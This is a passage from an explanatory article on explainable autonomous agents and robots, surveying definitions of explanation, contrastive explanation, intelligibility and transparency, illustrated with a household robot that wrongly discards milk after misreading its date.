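# Explanation and intelligibility in autonomous agents and robots: definitions and types of explanation

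## Why the behaviour of agents and robots needs its own account of explanation

Explainable agents and robots are machines that can tell people what they did and why. Research in this area draws on artificial intelligence, robotics and psychology. It studies *autonomous agents*, which are software systems or robots that choose their own actions to pursue a goal, such as a delivery drone, a program that rebooks airline passengers, or a robot that fetches and carries things in a flat. Researchers call an agent's ability to explain its actions and the reasons for them *explainable agency* or *goal-driven explainable AI*. The person who receives the explanation is the *explainee*.

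Suppose a woman tells her household robot to tidy the kitchen and goes out. While she is away, it throws out a carton of milk without asking her. Its goal was a clean fridge, and it believed that the milk had expired (a "belief" here is an entry in the robot's memory that steers its actions). The belief was false because the vision system had misread the date on the carton. If she asks why the milk is in the bin, the robot could truthfully mention the goal, the belief or the misreading. The goal alone would not explain why it threw out the milk but kept the butter, and anyone who did not know that the robot checks dates would be puzzled to hear only about the misreading.

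### How agents decide what to do

What an agent can report depends a good deal on how it chooses its actions. In one long-established design, the agent builds an explicit plan by keeping a symbolic model of its surroundings, predicting what each action would change, and searching for a sequence that leads to the goal. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the programmer writes out beliefs, goals and chosen plans as separate items, and the program reasons over them to pick an action. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes BDI agents as comparatively easy to explain. The program keeps a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions, and an explanation routine looks up the ones behind a given action. The routine still has to choose among them, since not everything in the log helps the listener.

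Learned policies have no such list. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns a *policy*, a function π that maps each situation s to an action, π(s) = a, or to probabilities over several actions. Training pushes the policy towards actions that collect the most reward over time. If the policy is a neural network, the milk-discarding robot may contain nothing identifiable as the goal "clean fridge".

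Other agents are built on language models. The model reads a request in ordinary words, calls a tool such as a search engine or a booking system, and uses the result to choose its next call. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, call this the dominant kind of AI agent today. According to *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), some of these agents run on their own for hours or days, which leaves a great deal of behaviour to explain. Language models now drive robots as well, often enough for Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) to systematically review people's interactions with such robots in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*.

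A single robot often mixes several of these designs. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) had a TIAGo, a commercial wheeled robot, help around a home. A task planner turns each request into a sequence of skills. One drives the robot from room to room; another asks a passer-by for help by stepping through a fixed set of states; a third recommends pizza recipes using a small decision tree learned from examples. The person in the kitchen doesn't know about these components and, as Love and colleagues point out, asks why the robot did not go to the kitchen rather than why pose estimation failed.

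### One output, or a course of action

Most research on explainable AI explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a given input, which is a narrower task than explaining a robot's behaviour over time. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) call explanations of single outputs *data-driven* and contrast them with *goal-driven* explanations, in which an agent or robot explains its behaviour to a lay user.

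Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) state the contrast formally in *From Features to Actions*. In the data-driven case, the system computes y = f(x), and an explanation divides the credit for the output y among the parts of the input x. Their example is a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, give the user a list of the words that counted most. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to one advertisement, and SHAP assigns each word a share of the prediction.

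An agent produces a *trajectory* instead:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ the action it takes and oₜ what it observes afterwards. If an agent handles airline bookings, a customer or supervisor may want to know why it chose one tool over another, why it abandoned a strategy halfway, or why it never recovered from an early mistake. These questions can't be answered by dividing credit among the parts of a single input x, because the answers depend on how one step led to the next.

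Chaduvula and colleagues also tested the point by running an agent on fifty airline customer-service tasks. A second language model read the log of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six behavioural rules the agent had broken. One rule required the agent to keep a consistent record of the situation as it changed. The agent broke that rule in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5% of the runs in which it broke the rule and in 73.5% of the rest. The team then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from which rules the agent had broken, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked the rules sensibly by overall importance, but it could not show where a particular run had gone wrong.

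That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because six yes-or-no marks per run contain no information about when anything happened, and no method could have recovered the timing from them. Fifty runs is also a small sample, and on a second benchmark, made up of web errands, the agent succeeded so rarely (2 of 33 tasks) that we can learn little from the comparison. The main reason to treat trajectories separately is the form of the questions people ask. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that SHAP or LIME can be informative about a single step, provided the explanation also covers the agent's alternatives and its state at that moment.

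A single incident can call for both kinds of explanation. Suppose a robot's vision system misreads the date on a carton and the robot puts the carton in the bin. A data-driven explanation would address the misreading, perhaps with a map of the pixels that influenced it, while a goal-driven explanation would address why the robot binned the carton. Learned policies blur the line further. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. For these agents, researchers have borrowed LIME and SHAP directly from work on classifiers.

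Robots are harder to explain than software without a body, according to *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), because they act physically on their surroundings, which widens the range of behaviour that may need explaining, and because their humanlike features shape what people expect of them. People also expect explanations from agents without bodies. According to *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people ascribe intentions to autonomous agents much as they do to other people, look for the same sort of explanation, and tend to make one up if the agent offers none.

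### From MYCIN to the household robot

People have wanted machines to explain themselves for about as long as machines have given advice. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, used if-then rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs for patients with meningitis or blood infections. A doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion, and MYCIN listed the rules it had used. If the doctor asked why it needed a piece of information, MYCIN showed the rule that used the answer. Asking "why" repeatedly led up the chain of reasoning to the top goal. Scott, Clancey and colleagues gave a practical motive for such explanations in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, writing that experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that models an expert if it can explain its actions.

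MYCIN only asked questions and gave advice, but its answers to "why" already had something of the goal-driven form, since they justified an action (asking a question) by the goal it served. However, MYCIN could only cite a rule, not explain why the rule was a good one. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* attributes this to how the rules linked symptoms to diagnoses, condensing models of disease that the program did not contain. When MYCIN's builders reused its explanations to teach students, they were surprised by how little the explanations accomplished. A robot that answered the question about the milk with "expired items go in the bin" would similarly be citing a rule without explaining the reason for it.

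Later researchers applied explanation to agents that act. Examples include BDI programs that played firefighters in virtual training for crisis teams and a personal health assistant that explained itself to children with type 1 diabetes. In the 2010s, the success of deep neural networks, whose workings nobody could interpret directly, drew most of the attention to data-driven explanation. Work on explaining agents and robots also increased in those years. Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's data protection law.

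Current systems draw on much of this history at once. Love and colleagues gave each skill of the TIAGo robot its own explainer. A language model explains navigation from the logs, a causal model explains requests for help, and LIME identifies the ingredient that decided a pizza recommendation. A selector then chooses which explainer answers the user's question. Across 180 combinations of scenario and question, this system identified the root cause more often than either of the two systems they built for comparison. One used a language model to explain all the robot's skills, and the other combined all the explainers instead of selecting among them.

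### The field in 2019

Anjomshoae and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to review work on goal-driven explanation. They collected 303 papers and kept 62, all from the decade up to 2018. A paper had to contribute a model, an architecture or an implementation, and its agent had to communicate the explanation explicitly. The second requirement excluded robots that avoid the need for explanation by behaving as people expect. Two of the 62 papers were from 2009 and eighteen were from 2018.

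Many of the papers gave more than one motive for explanation. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 28 papers, followed by trust in 22. Better collaboration between people and machines appeared in sixteen, and having the machine communicate its intentions in twelve. Control over the agent, such as deciding how much autonomy to grant it, appeared in eight, education in four, and debugging in three. These are the motives researchers stated, and only tests with users could show whether an explanation in fact made anyone trust a robot more or work with it better.

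Of the 62 papers, 59% reported a user study, often with a rather simple scenario, 9% used some computed measure, and the remaining 32% included no evaluation. Only 16% adapted the explanation to the person receiving it, for example to a user's age, and 41% took account of neither the person nor the situation. This is odd for a field that defines itself by its service to lay users. Most of the systems in the review would have given a child and a repair technician the same answer about the milk, though the two would presumably need different ones.

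Anjomshoae and colleagues organised the work by three phases, which they took over from an earlier paper:

- *Explanation generation* produces the material that justifies the action. For the milk, the robot would have to find in its records the goal of a clean fridge, the belief about the expiry date and perhaps the reading from the camera.
- *Explanation communication* settles what exactly to pass on and how: a spoken sentence, a text message, a photograph of the carton with the date circled.
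- *Explanation reception* concerns how well the person understands. The owner might now realise that the robot can misread dates, or she might conclude that it dislikes milk.

They added a loop to these phases, from reception back to generation, because one message may not be enough. The owner may reply that the milk was fresh, and the robot then has to give a further explanation that starts from what she already knows. Much of the research did not come close to this. Communication came up most often in the unfinished work listed in the 62 papers (29%), followed by evaluation (20%).

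### Growth since then

The field has since grown large enough to need separate surveys for its parts. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on reinforcement learning agents alone. That is four times the 2019 total, but the counts are not strictly comparable because Saulières also includes methods that make a policy readable by design, without any message to a user. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) cover self-driving vehicles in the 46 pages of *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) systematically reviews a single question within the reception phase.

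Testing seems not to have kept pace. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) selected 22 papers from 803 search results, all of which build explanation methods for autonomous systems. Only half propose a way to evaluate the explanations, which is low given that all 22 had passed a quality check that gave credit for evaluation. Eighteen of the 22 report experiments run only in simulation.

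Many tools now analyse the logs of language-model agents, but Vineis and colleagues observe that nearly all of them help developers find faults. They know of no earlier framework that explains an agent's decisions to its end users. The basic vocabulary is also unsettled. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues found no agreed concept of explanation in robotics, five years after Anjomshoae and colleagues reported that the field had no shared definitions.

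## What counts as an explanation

Researchers across explainable AI also still do not agree on what an explanation is, as Saeed and Omlin (2021) reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, drawing on 58 papers about the field's open problems. They give similar ideas different names and use the same name for different ideas. Some of this confusion comes from ordinary English, where "explanation" can mean working out why something happened, the resulting answer, or telling somebody else.

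### Finding, answering and telling

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to each other. Miller distinguishes three senses of explanation. In the *cognitive process*, someone identifies the causes of an event and selects some of them as the explanation. The *product* is the resulting explanation, which Miller defines as an answer to a why-question. The *social process* transfers knowledge from explainer to explainee, usually so that the explainee has enough information to understand the causes.

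Any of these can occur without the others. A technician who finds the misread date in the robot's memory and tells nobody has gone through the cognitive process and has a product, but no social process has occurred. A robot could also skip the cognitive process and recite a sentence that a programmer stored for every item it throws out.

A why-question puts "why" in front of a yes-or-no question and presupposes that the answer is yes. For example, "Why did the robot throw out the milk?" presupposes that the robot threw it out. Philosophers call the fact to be explained the *explanandum* and the answer the *explanans*. Miller sets aside explanations that cite no causes, such as explaining what someone meant by a remark, so telling the owner what a robot's beep means would fall outside the account. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows that a decision was good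 but does not necessarily describe how the agent reached it. "Expired milk can make people ill" would justify throwing out an expired carton even if the robot's program did not take illness into account.

Pat Langley's work defines a capacity of the agent instead of a single explanation. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave explainable agency its original definition, as a task. An agent with complex objectives that take time to achieve must produce:

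- records of the decisions it made while planning, acting and monitoring its progress;
- summary reports of its mental and physical activities, in terms accessible to people;
- understandable answers to questions about specific choices and the reasons for them.

One example is a military robot that carries out a mission and then attends a debriefing. It should be able to name the alternatives it considered, describe its actions at different levels of detail, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It should do this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities familiar to people.

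Two years later, *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) gave a much shorter definition, under which a system has explainable agency if it can provide "on request, the reasons for its activities". The definition no longer includes records and summary reports, though Langley still expects the agent to store its decisions so that it can answer. It also adds the phrase "on request", which matters in one of the hard cases below.

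### Miller's four claims

Miller draws four findings from the social sciences and believes that most AI researchers do not know them.

The best-known feature of explanations is that they are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the *fact* and Q is the *foil*, the alternative they have in mind. They often leave the foil unsaid and expect the listener to infer it from the situation or the tone of voice.

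People also select which causes to include in an explanation. The milk ended up in the bin partly because the dairy printed a date on it, electricity charged the robot and the owner asked for a tidy kitchen. People seldom want the whole list, and they are good at picking one or two causes from it, though cognitive biases influence their choice. Lipton's *Making a Difference* shows how the foil can guide this choice. A peasant may blame a famine in India on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing food. They can both be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

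Explanations are social, in that the explainer fits them to what the explainee already seems to believe. For example, an owner who knows that the robot checks dates only needs to be told that it read this date as past.

Citing probabilities seldom improves an explanation. Suppose the robot answers, "I throw out 90% of the cartons I find at the back of the fridge." The owner still doesn't know why so many of those cartons need throwing out. According to Miller, a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless it comes with a cause, such as people forgetting what is at the back until it has expired. Miller accepts that an explanation should be likely to be true, but adds that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a given person.

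The philosophy of science offers some support for this last claim. Ruben's *Explaining Explanation* (1990) gives the example of a uranium nucleus whose chance of decaying at a particular moment may be as low as 10⁻³⁸. When it decays, physicists cite the "tunnel effect" as the explanation, even though the decay was extremely improbable given that effect. On this view, an explanation need not show that the event was to be expected. Ruben agrees with the philosopher Wesley Salmon that statistics matter to explanation only indirectly, as evidence of causes, and that the causes may themselves work by chance.

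Miller's evidence comes mainly from people explaining things to other people. Applying it to robots assumes that people tend to look for the same sort of explanation from an agent as from a person. That seems a reasonable starting assumption, but it needs testing with robots.

### One carton, two foils

Suppose the owner comes home and asks, "Why did you throw out the milk?" She might mean "rather than keep it" or "rather than ask me first". To see how the answers differ, assume that the robot contacts her only when it is unsure of a date, and that its vision system misread this date with high confidence.

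Suppose a robot throws out a user's milk without asking her, and she wants to know why. The right explanation depends on her foil, the alternative she has in mind. If her foil is keeping the milk, the robot should answer that it believed the milk had expired. If her foil is asking first, that answer doesn't help, because the robot would have believed the same thing if it had called her. To explain why it didn't ask, it has to mention its confidence in its reading of the date and the rule about when to contact her. Those facts don't explain why it threw the milk out rather than keeping it, because it would have kept the milk if it had read a later date with the same confidence.

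Miller makes the same point with an example in which Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since she would have been just as hot in either case.

Lipton turns this into a general condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Lipton's standard example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a few of them. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, Smith's syphilis explains the difference, provided Jones did not have syphilis.

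As Lipton admits, the condition is easy to apply when there are two real cases to compare. "Why throw out the milk rather than the butter?" is such a comparison, because both were in the fridge and the robot recorded only the milk as expired. "Why throw the milk out rather than keep it?" is harder, since there was one carton and the robot never kept it. Lipton suggests that we often compare real cases as a substitute for the comparison we would prefer, between what happened to something and what would have happened to it in slightly different circumstances. Nobody can observe a Smith who never had syphilis, but a programmer can often approximate this comparison with a robot by changing the stored date, running the decision again and seeing whether the carton stays in the fridge.

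### Are all explanations contrastive?

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that every explanation has a foil, whether or not anyone mentions it. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, reviews the debate. Applied to the milk, the main argument for the claim runs as follows:

1. "Why did the robot throw out the milk?" is ambiguous between several questions with different foils.
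2. Those questions need different answers.
3. Whether an answer is satisfactory therefore depends on which question the speaker meant.
4. So nothing can satisfactorily answer "Why P?" until the foil is fixed.
5. What an explanation explains is therefore always "P rather than Q", and never P alone.

The first two steps hold for the milk, and other cases are easy to find. The philosopher Khalifa, a contrastivist, notes that "Why did Jane rather than John do well in chemistry?" has a very different answer from "Why did Jane do well in chemistry rather than in biology?" But the conclusion is about all explanations, and examples cannot show that every why-question is ambiguous in this way.

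Ruben denies that all explanations are contrastive. Suppose someone explains why Carl is a good philosopher by describing his excellent training. We could ask why Carl is a good philosopher rather than a good carpenter, but the explanation seems complete without that contrast. A contrastivist can reply that the contrast is with Carl's not being a good philosopher. Ruben thinks "P rather than not-P" is just a long-winded way of writing "P", so a contrastivist who gives this reply concedes his point.

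Ruben's other objection is that ordinary theories of explanation can already handle genuine contrasts. Explaining "P rather than Q" requires a connection between P and Q's not happening, as well as an explanation of each. Someone could explain why snow is white and why grass isn't red without explaining why snow is white *rather than* grass being red, because the two facts are unrelated. Ruben describes two kinds of connection. Sometimes P physically prevents Q, as a stone's being in London prevents its being in Boston at the same time. In other examples, such as Smith and Jones, a necessary cause was present in one case and absent in the other. Both connections are ordinary facts that can be stated without "rather than", so Ruben sees no need for a special theory of contrast.

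This reduction is plausible but incomplete. Ruben allows that there may be other kinds of contrast, but does not discuss those that involve choice, which people are most likely to ask a robot about. If an owner asks why the robot binned a carton instead of keeping it, the answer that binning it prevented the robot from keeping it would be true but unhelpful.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, report Ruben's objection without trying to refute it. They reply on practical grounds that a contrastive explanation is simpler to produce than a complete account of how a system works, because it concerns one particular case, and they cite Miller's review for evidence that people prefer such explanations. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider",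 it is enough to mention that the animal has six legs, since spiders have eight. Without a foil, the explanation would also have to cover wings, eyes and stingers, because bees and flies have six legs too.

A computer can search for such answers directly. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a method, which Wachter helped to develop, that solves

arg min_c max_λ λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here x is the information the system had, f(c) is its output for altered information c, T is the foil (the output the questioner had in mind), and d measures how far c is from x. A large λ heavily penalizes missing T, so the search looks for the smallest change to x that would have produced T. If T is "keep the milk", the search might return a later date on the carton. If T is "ask first", it might return the same date with a less confident reading. The method doesn't require knowing how f works internally,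 but it returns only one alternative, which may not be one the user cares about.

The practical reply does not answer Ruben's first objection, because contrastive answers can be useful even if some explanations are not contrastive. A cause can explain a contrast without fully explaining the event itself. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, but it does not fully explain why Smith has it, because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. We can also have a plain explanation without a contrastive one. Suppose a robot's learned policy gives a probability of 0.1 to binning the carton and 0.9 to keeping it, and the robot bins it. We can describe how the action came about, but everything before the random draw would have been the same if the robot had kept the carton. No difference apart from the draw itself explains why the robot binned the carton rather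 than keeping it.

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is enormous, and he thinks a foil is a good way to indicate which part of it one wants to hear about. People who build robots need little more than this, because they can design a robot to find out the foil and answer accordingly without settling whether every explanation must have one.

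### Must the robot mean to explain?

For their 2019 review, Anjomshoae and colleagues required an explanation to be a *communicative act*, which none of these philosophers would require. They define a communicative act as an action that an agent performs to increase another agent's knowledge of it. The act can be a message in words, an image on a screen or a pattern of coloured lights.

The requirement excludes both robots that simply behave as people expect and anything that people find out for themselves. If the owner watches the robot hold the carton up to its camera and concludes that it is reading the date, she has learned why it acts as it does, but the robot has not explained anything. The same is true of a technician who reads the robot's memory. The requirement also excludes explanations from third parties, such as the manufacturer's helpline, whereas Miller expressly allows one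 agent to explain another's decisions.

It is less clear what "intention" means for a machine. A BDI agent might have an explicit goal that the owner should know why the milk is gone, and pursuing that goal would count as intending to inform her. A lamp wired to a battery sensor has no such goal, and only the engineer who fitted it intended to inform anyone. The lamp communicates only if the designer's intention counts as well as the robot's, and by that standard a lot of other equipment communicates too, including the fuel gauge in a car.

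The words "knowledge of it" also cause difficulty. Taken literally, the definition covers "I believed that the milk had expired", which is about the robot, but not "The milk had expired", which is about milk. That happens to be a good result here, because the milk had not expired.

A communicative act is also not enough for an explanation. A robot that announces "I am in the hall" adds to its owner's knowledge of it without explaining anything. The requirement works better for choosing papers to review than as a general definition.

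### Four hard cases

The definitions often agree on a clear answer to a direct question. They differ on the four cases in this table.

| Definition | Complete log of the robot's computations | Coloured warning light | True answer that nobody understands | Correct answer to a question nobody asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, product: an answer to a why-question | No | If it answers one | Yes | Yes |
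| Miller, social process: passing on knowledge so that someone understands | No | If the viewer knows what it means | A failed attempt | Yes, if someone learns from it |
| Langley and colleagues: records, reports and understandable answers | At most the records | No | No | Yes, in a summary report |
| Langley: reasons, on request | Only if it gives reasons and someone requests it | No | By the wording, yes | No |
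| Anjomshoae and colleagues: an act intended to inform | Only if the robot sends it for that purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the robot logs every calculation between the camera image and the movement of its arm, the log will certainly contain the cause of what happened to the milk. Miller calls extracting and displaying a causal chain *causal attribution*, which is only one part of explaining. The owner might work out an explanation from the log, but then she would be doing the explaining herself. For Lewis, by contrast, the log is full of explanatory information, and handing it over could count as explaining, though not very helpfully. Langley and colleagues require records that include the alternatives the agent considered and its reasons for choosing among them, which a list of multiplications inside a neural network would not provide.

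Ruben distinguishes between a poor explanation and no explanation at all. A good explanation meets the audience's interests and makes the right assumptions about what they already believe, so one could call the log a very poor explanation. Miller's stricter view seems more useful for robotics, because otherwise any robot with enough storage would count as explaining itself.

Suppose the robot has stopped in the hall and a red lamp is on. If the owner knows that red means a flat battery, she can tell from the lamp why the robot stopped. If red only means "fault", she learns that something is wrong but not what. Miller does not require explanations to be in words, so the lamp can count as one when it indicates a flat battery. It falls short of Langley's definitions because it comes on without a request and cannot answer questions about the robot's choices. It also can't adjust to a foil, so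 an owner who wants to know why the robot stopped in the hall rather than going back to its charger will see the same red lamp.

A robot asked why it acted might give a true answer that nobody understands, such as "The posterior distribution over expiry dates placed 0.97 of its mass before today." This answers a why-question, so it counts as an explanation in Miller's sense of a product, but the social process of explaining has not achieved its aim. Langley and colleagues exclude it because they ask for understandable answers. Langley's one-sentence definition omits the word "understandable", but elsewhere in the same paper Langley asks for reasons in terms that people can understand. Anjomshoae and colleagues consider the intention to inform sufficient and treat the explainee's understanding as a separate phase.

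Saeed and Omlin instead define explainability as giving insights to a particular audience to meet a need, and interpretability as the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows. With either approach, if the definition includes understanding, whether something is an explanation depends on who hears it. If a statistician understood the sentence about the posterior, it would explain the incident to her but not to the owner.

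A robot might tell its owner when she comes home, "I threw out the milk because I believed it had expired," though she hadn't asked and may not have noticed that the milk was gone. Langley's shorter definition does not require a robot to volunteer this explanation, but the summary reports in the earlier definition could include it. The earlier definition is better on this point because an owner cannot ask about something she doesn't know happened, and a robot that waits for questions may leave its mistakes undiscovered.

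An explanation can also answer the wrong question. Ruben retells an anecdote in which a priest asks the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs at all. The robot makes the same mistake if it replies "I believed it had expired" to an owner who wants to know why it didn't ask her first. A contrastivist would call this a correct explanation of a different contrast, and Lewis could call it a true but wrong piece of the causal history. Miller suggests that a system could ask the person for the foil or infer it, perhaps from what would strike her as abnormal, or from her gaze and gestures. If the robot has always asked before throwing food away, it has good grounds to guess that she wants to know why it didn't ask this time.

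## Intelligibility and transparency

If the robot had sent its owner a photograph of the carton with the date it had read, she might have caught the mistake without asking. Researchers call this openness *intelligibility* or *transparency*. It is broader than explanation, because a system can show what it is doing before anyone wonders about it. Intelligibility has one influential definition, while transparency has several, some of which conflict.

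### Intelligibility and the thermostat

Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), wrote about "context-aware" systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer. Such a system might redirect a person's phone calls to the office they have walked into, or share people's notes because it has detected them at the same conference. Bellotti and Edwards call a system intelligible if it can represent to its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it.

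Bellotti and Edwards start from a limit on what machines can infer. An air conditioner can measure the temperature of a room, but it can't determine whether the room is too hot, because that depends on who is there and whether they have just come back from a jog. The people in the room have to judge that, so they need to understand the machine. An ordinary thermostat helps by displaying its target temperature. If the setting looks reasonable and the room is still very hot, the user can infer that the cooling is faulty. Bellotti and Edwards then imagine a thermostat that is in an unknown place or has no display. The cooling might work as well as before, but the user would find it much harder to get the temperature she wants.

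The thermostat does not explain anything in Miller's sense, because it does not answer a why-question. The user works out the explanation herself from the displayed number and a rough idea of how cooling works. A robot can also explain an action without being fully intelligible. If it says "I believed the milk had expired", its owner learns the reason for the action but not where the belief came from, which is what she most needed to know. Lim and Dey later divided intelligibility into the separate questions users ask.

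Bellotti and Edwards propose four design principles. They allow exceptions, but want designers to rule a principle out deliberately rather than forget it.

- Inform users of what the system can currently do and how it understands the situation.
- Give feedback, both on what will happen if the user does something and on what she is doing and has done.
- Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, particularly when people share restricted information.
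- Give users control over the system, and over other people's actions that affect them, especially where interests conflict.

A system can give users control without asking permission for everything. Bellotti and Edwards think AutoCorrect in Microsoft Word infuriated people mainly because it was hard to stop or correct. They recommend matching the form of control to the level of doubt about what the user wants. When the doubt is slight, the system can act and offer an easy way to correct the result. When the doubt is significant, it should ask the user to confirm first. When there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer the user a choice.

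This works for a word processor, but the rule doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. A robot that is nearly sure its owner wants expired milk thrown out would throw it out, and she can't undo that as easily as a spelling change. The rule also covers only doubt about what the user wants. The robot knew that its owner wanted expired milk thrown out, but it wrongly thought this carton had expired.

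### Why Bellotti and Edwards added accountability

When a system mediates between people, its users need to understand more than the machine itself. Bellotti and Edwards describe a system at Apple that played sounds when other users opened the public folders on someone's hard drive. The owners had chosen to share these folders, yet some were disturbed to learn how often strangers looked through them. At EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory, a system called PEPYS recorded people's activities and made inferences about them, often wrongly, without giving any feedback. One of the two authors was surprised to learn that it had tracked her before she volunteered to use it.

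In both places, people needed to know who was acting through the system and what happened to the information it gathered. Bellotti and Edwards therefore pair intelligibility with *accountability*, meaning that a system must make its users answerable to each other when it mediates actions that affect other people. They argue that people need to see what others are doing to respect it, and that people who know they are visible behave less antisocially. Suppose a flatmate had told the robot to clear out the fridge. The robot could show the owner all its beliefs about the milk without revealing who had given the order.

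They also use "accountable" in a second sense, to describe a system that can give an account of its own behaviour. They want systems to be able to do this, so they warn about a common approach to software design. Engineers like to build the part that senses and infers separately from the part that acts, so that they can reuse each one. The acting part then receives a conclusion such as "expired" without any record of how the sensing part reached it, and cannot explain it to a user who asks. Giving each skill a separate explainer, as in Love and colleagues' household robot, is one way to avoid this problem.

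### Transparency as a quality of the interface

Definitions of transparency differ partly because researchers write them for different purposes. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, concerns operators who supervise military robots. It defines transparency as how well an interface helps the operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

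They build on Endsley's theory of *situation awareness*, a person's knowledge of a changing environment. In this theory, people first perceive the elements of the situation, then comprehend what these mean together, and then project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues list what an agent should show to support each of these:

- Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions ("I am about to bin the milk").
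- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered ("The date on the carton has passed").
- Level 3 covers its predictions, with their uncertainty ("There will be no milk for breakfast, and there is a small chance that I misread the date").

Unlike Endsley's levels, those of Chen and colleagues need not build on each other. For example, an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues use "transparency" much as Bellotti and Edwards use "intelligibility". Both want a system to reveal its state, its grounds and what will happen next.

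Chen and colleagues want transparency to produce *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the reliability of the system. An operator with calibrated trust accepts the robot's suggestions when they are right and overrides them when they are wrong. A transparent interface should therefore make her trust an unreliable robot less.

In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Selkowitz and colleagues tested the model on a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot through a display. Each participant used four versions of the display: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three levels with uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better with the third version than with the second,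 and predicted its future state better with the third than with either of the first two. Adding uncertainty brought no further gain, and participants' workload did not differ between the displays.

Surprisingly, people understood the robot's reasoning better after the display added predictions, even though the second display already showed the reasoning. Perhaps people can more easily see why a robot chose a route when they can also see what it expected to happen. If so, people understand the three levels less independently than the displays present them. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% to 10% of the variation in scores (η² of about 0.06 to 0.10).

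Participants also reported the most trust with the third display, but showing that their trust was calibrated would require comparing it with the robot's reliability.

### Transparency as a faithful and explicit link

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, are concerned with agents that use machine learning, and ask how an account of the algorithm relates to the algorithm itself. They use the following notation:

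- L is the learning algorithm.
- R is the set of records it learns from, F the features in each record, and T the target it learns to predict.
- I is an *interpretation*, a function that takes L, R, F and T and returns a representation of L's logic.
- E is the *explanation*, which they describe as the user's understanding of L by means of I.

They write the relation as

E = I(L(R × F, T))

If the robot learned from examples which food to bin, each record in R is one item from a fridge. The features in F might be the type of food, the printed date and the number of days since someone opened the item, and T contains the labels "keep" and "bin".

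An interpretation I is *explicit* to the extent that its intended user can readily understand it, and *faithful* to the extent that its logic resembles that of the algorithm L. Transparency requires I to be explicit and its logic to match that of L, which Rosenfeld and Richardson write as I ≃ L. If L is a small decision tree, the robot can meet both conditions by displaying the tree. If L is a deep neural network, the owner needs a separate tool such as LIME to interpret it, and Rosenfeld and Richardson then call the system interpretable but not transparent. They also allow for *justification*, which for them, as for Miller, need not be faithful at all.

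The separation of explicitness from faithfulness is useful, and the equation is less so. E is supposed to be the user's understanding, but the right-hand side contains no user. Rosenfeld and Richardson themselves expect two users to arrive at different values of E from the same interpretation, which can't happen if I, L, R, F and T determine E. The formula needs another variable, for example

E = g(I(L(R × F, T)), u)

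where u stands for what the user already knows and g for what she makes of the interpretation. The notation also assumes that the agent learned from labelled examples. A robot that learned a policy from rewards has no T.

### Transparency as a graded requirement

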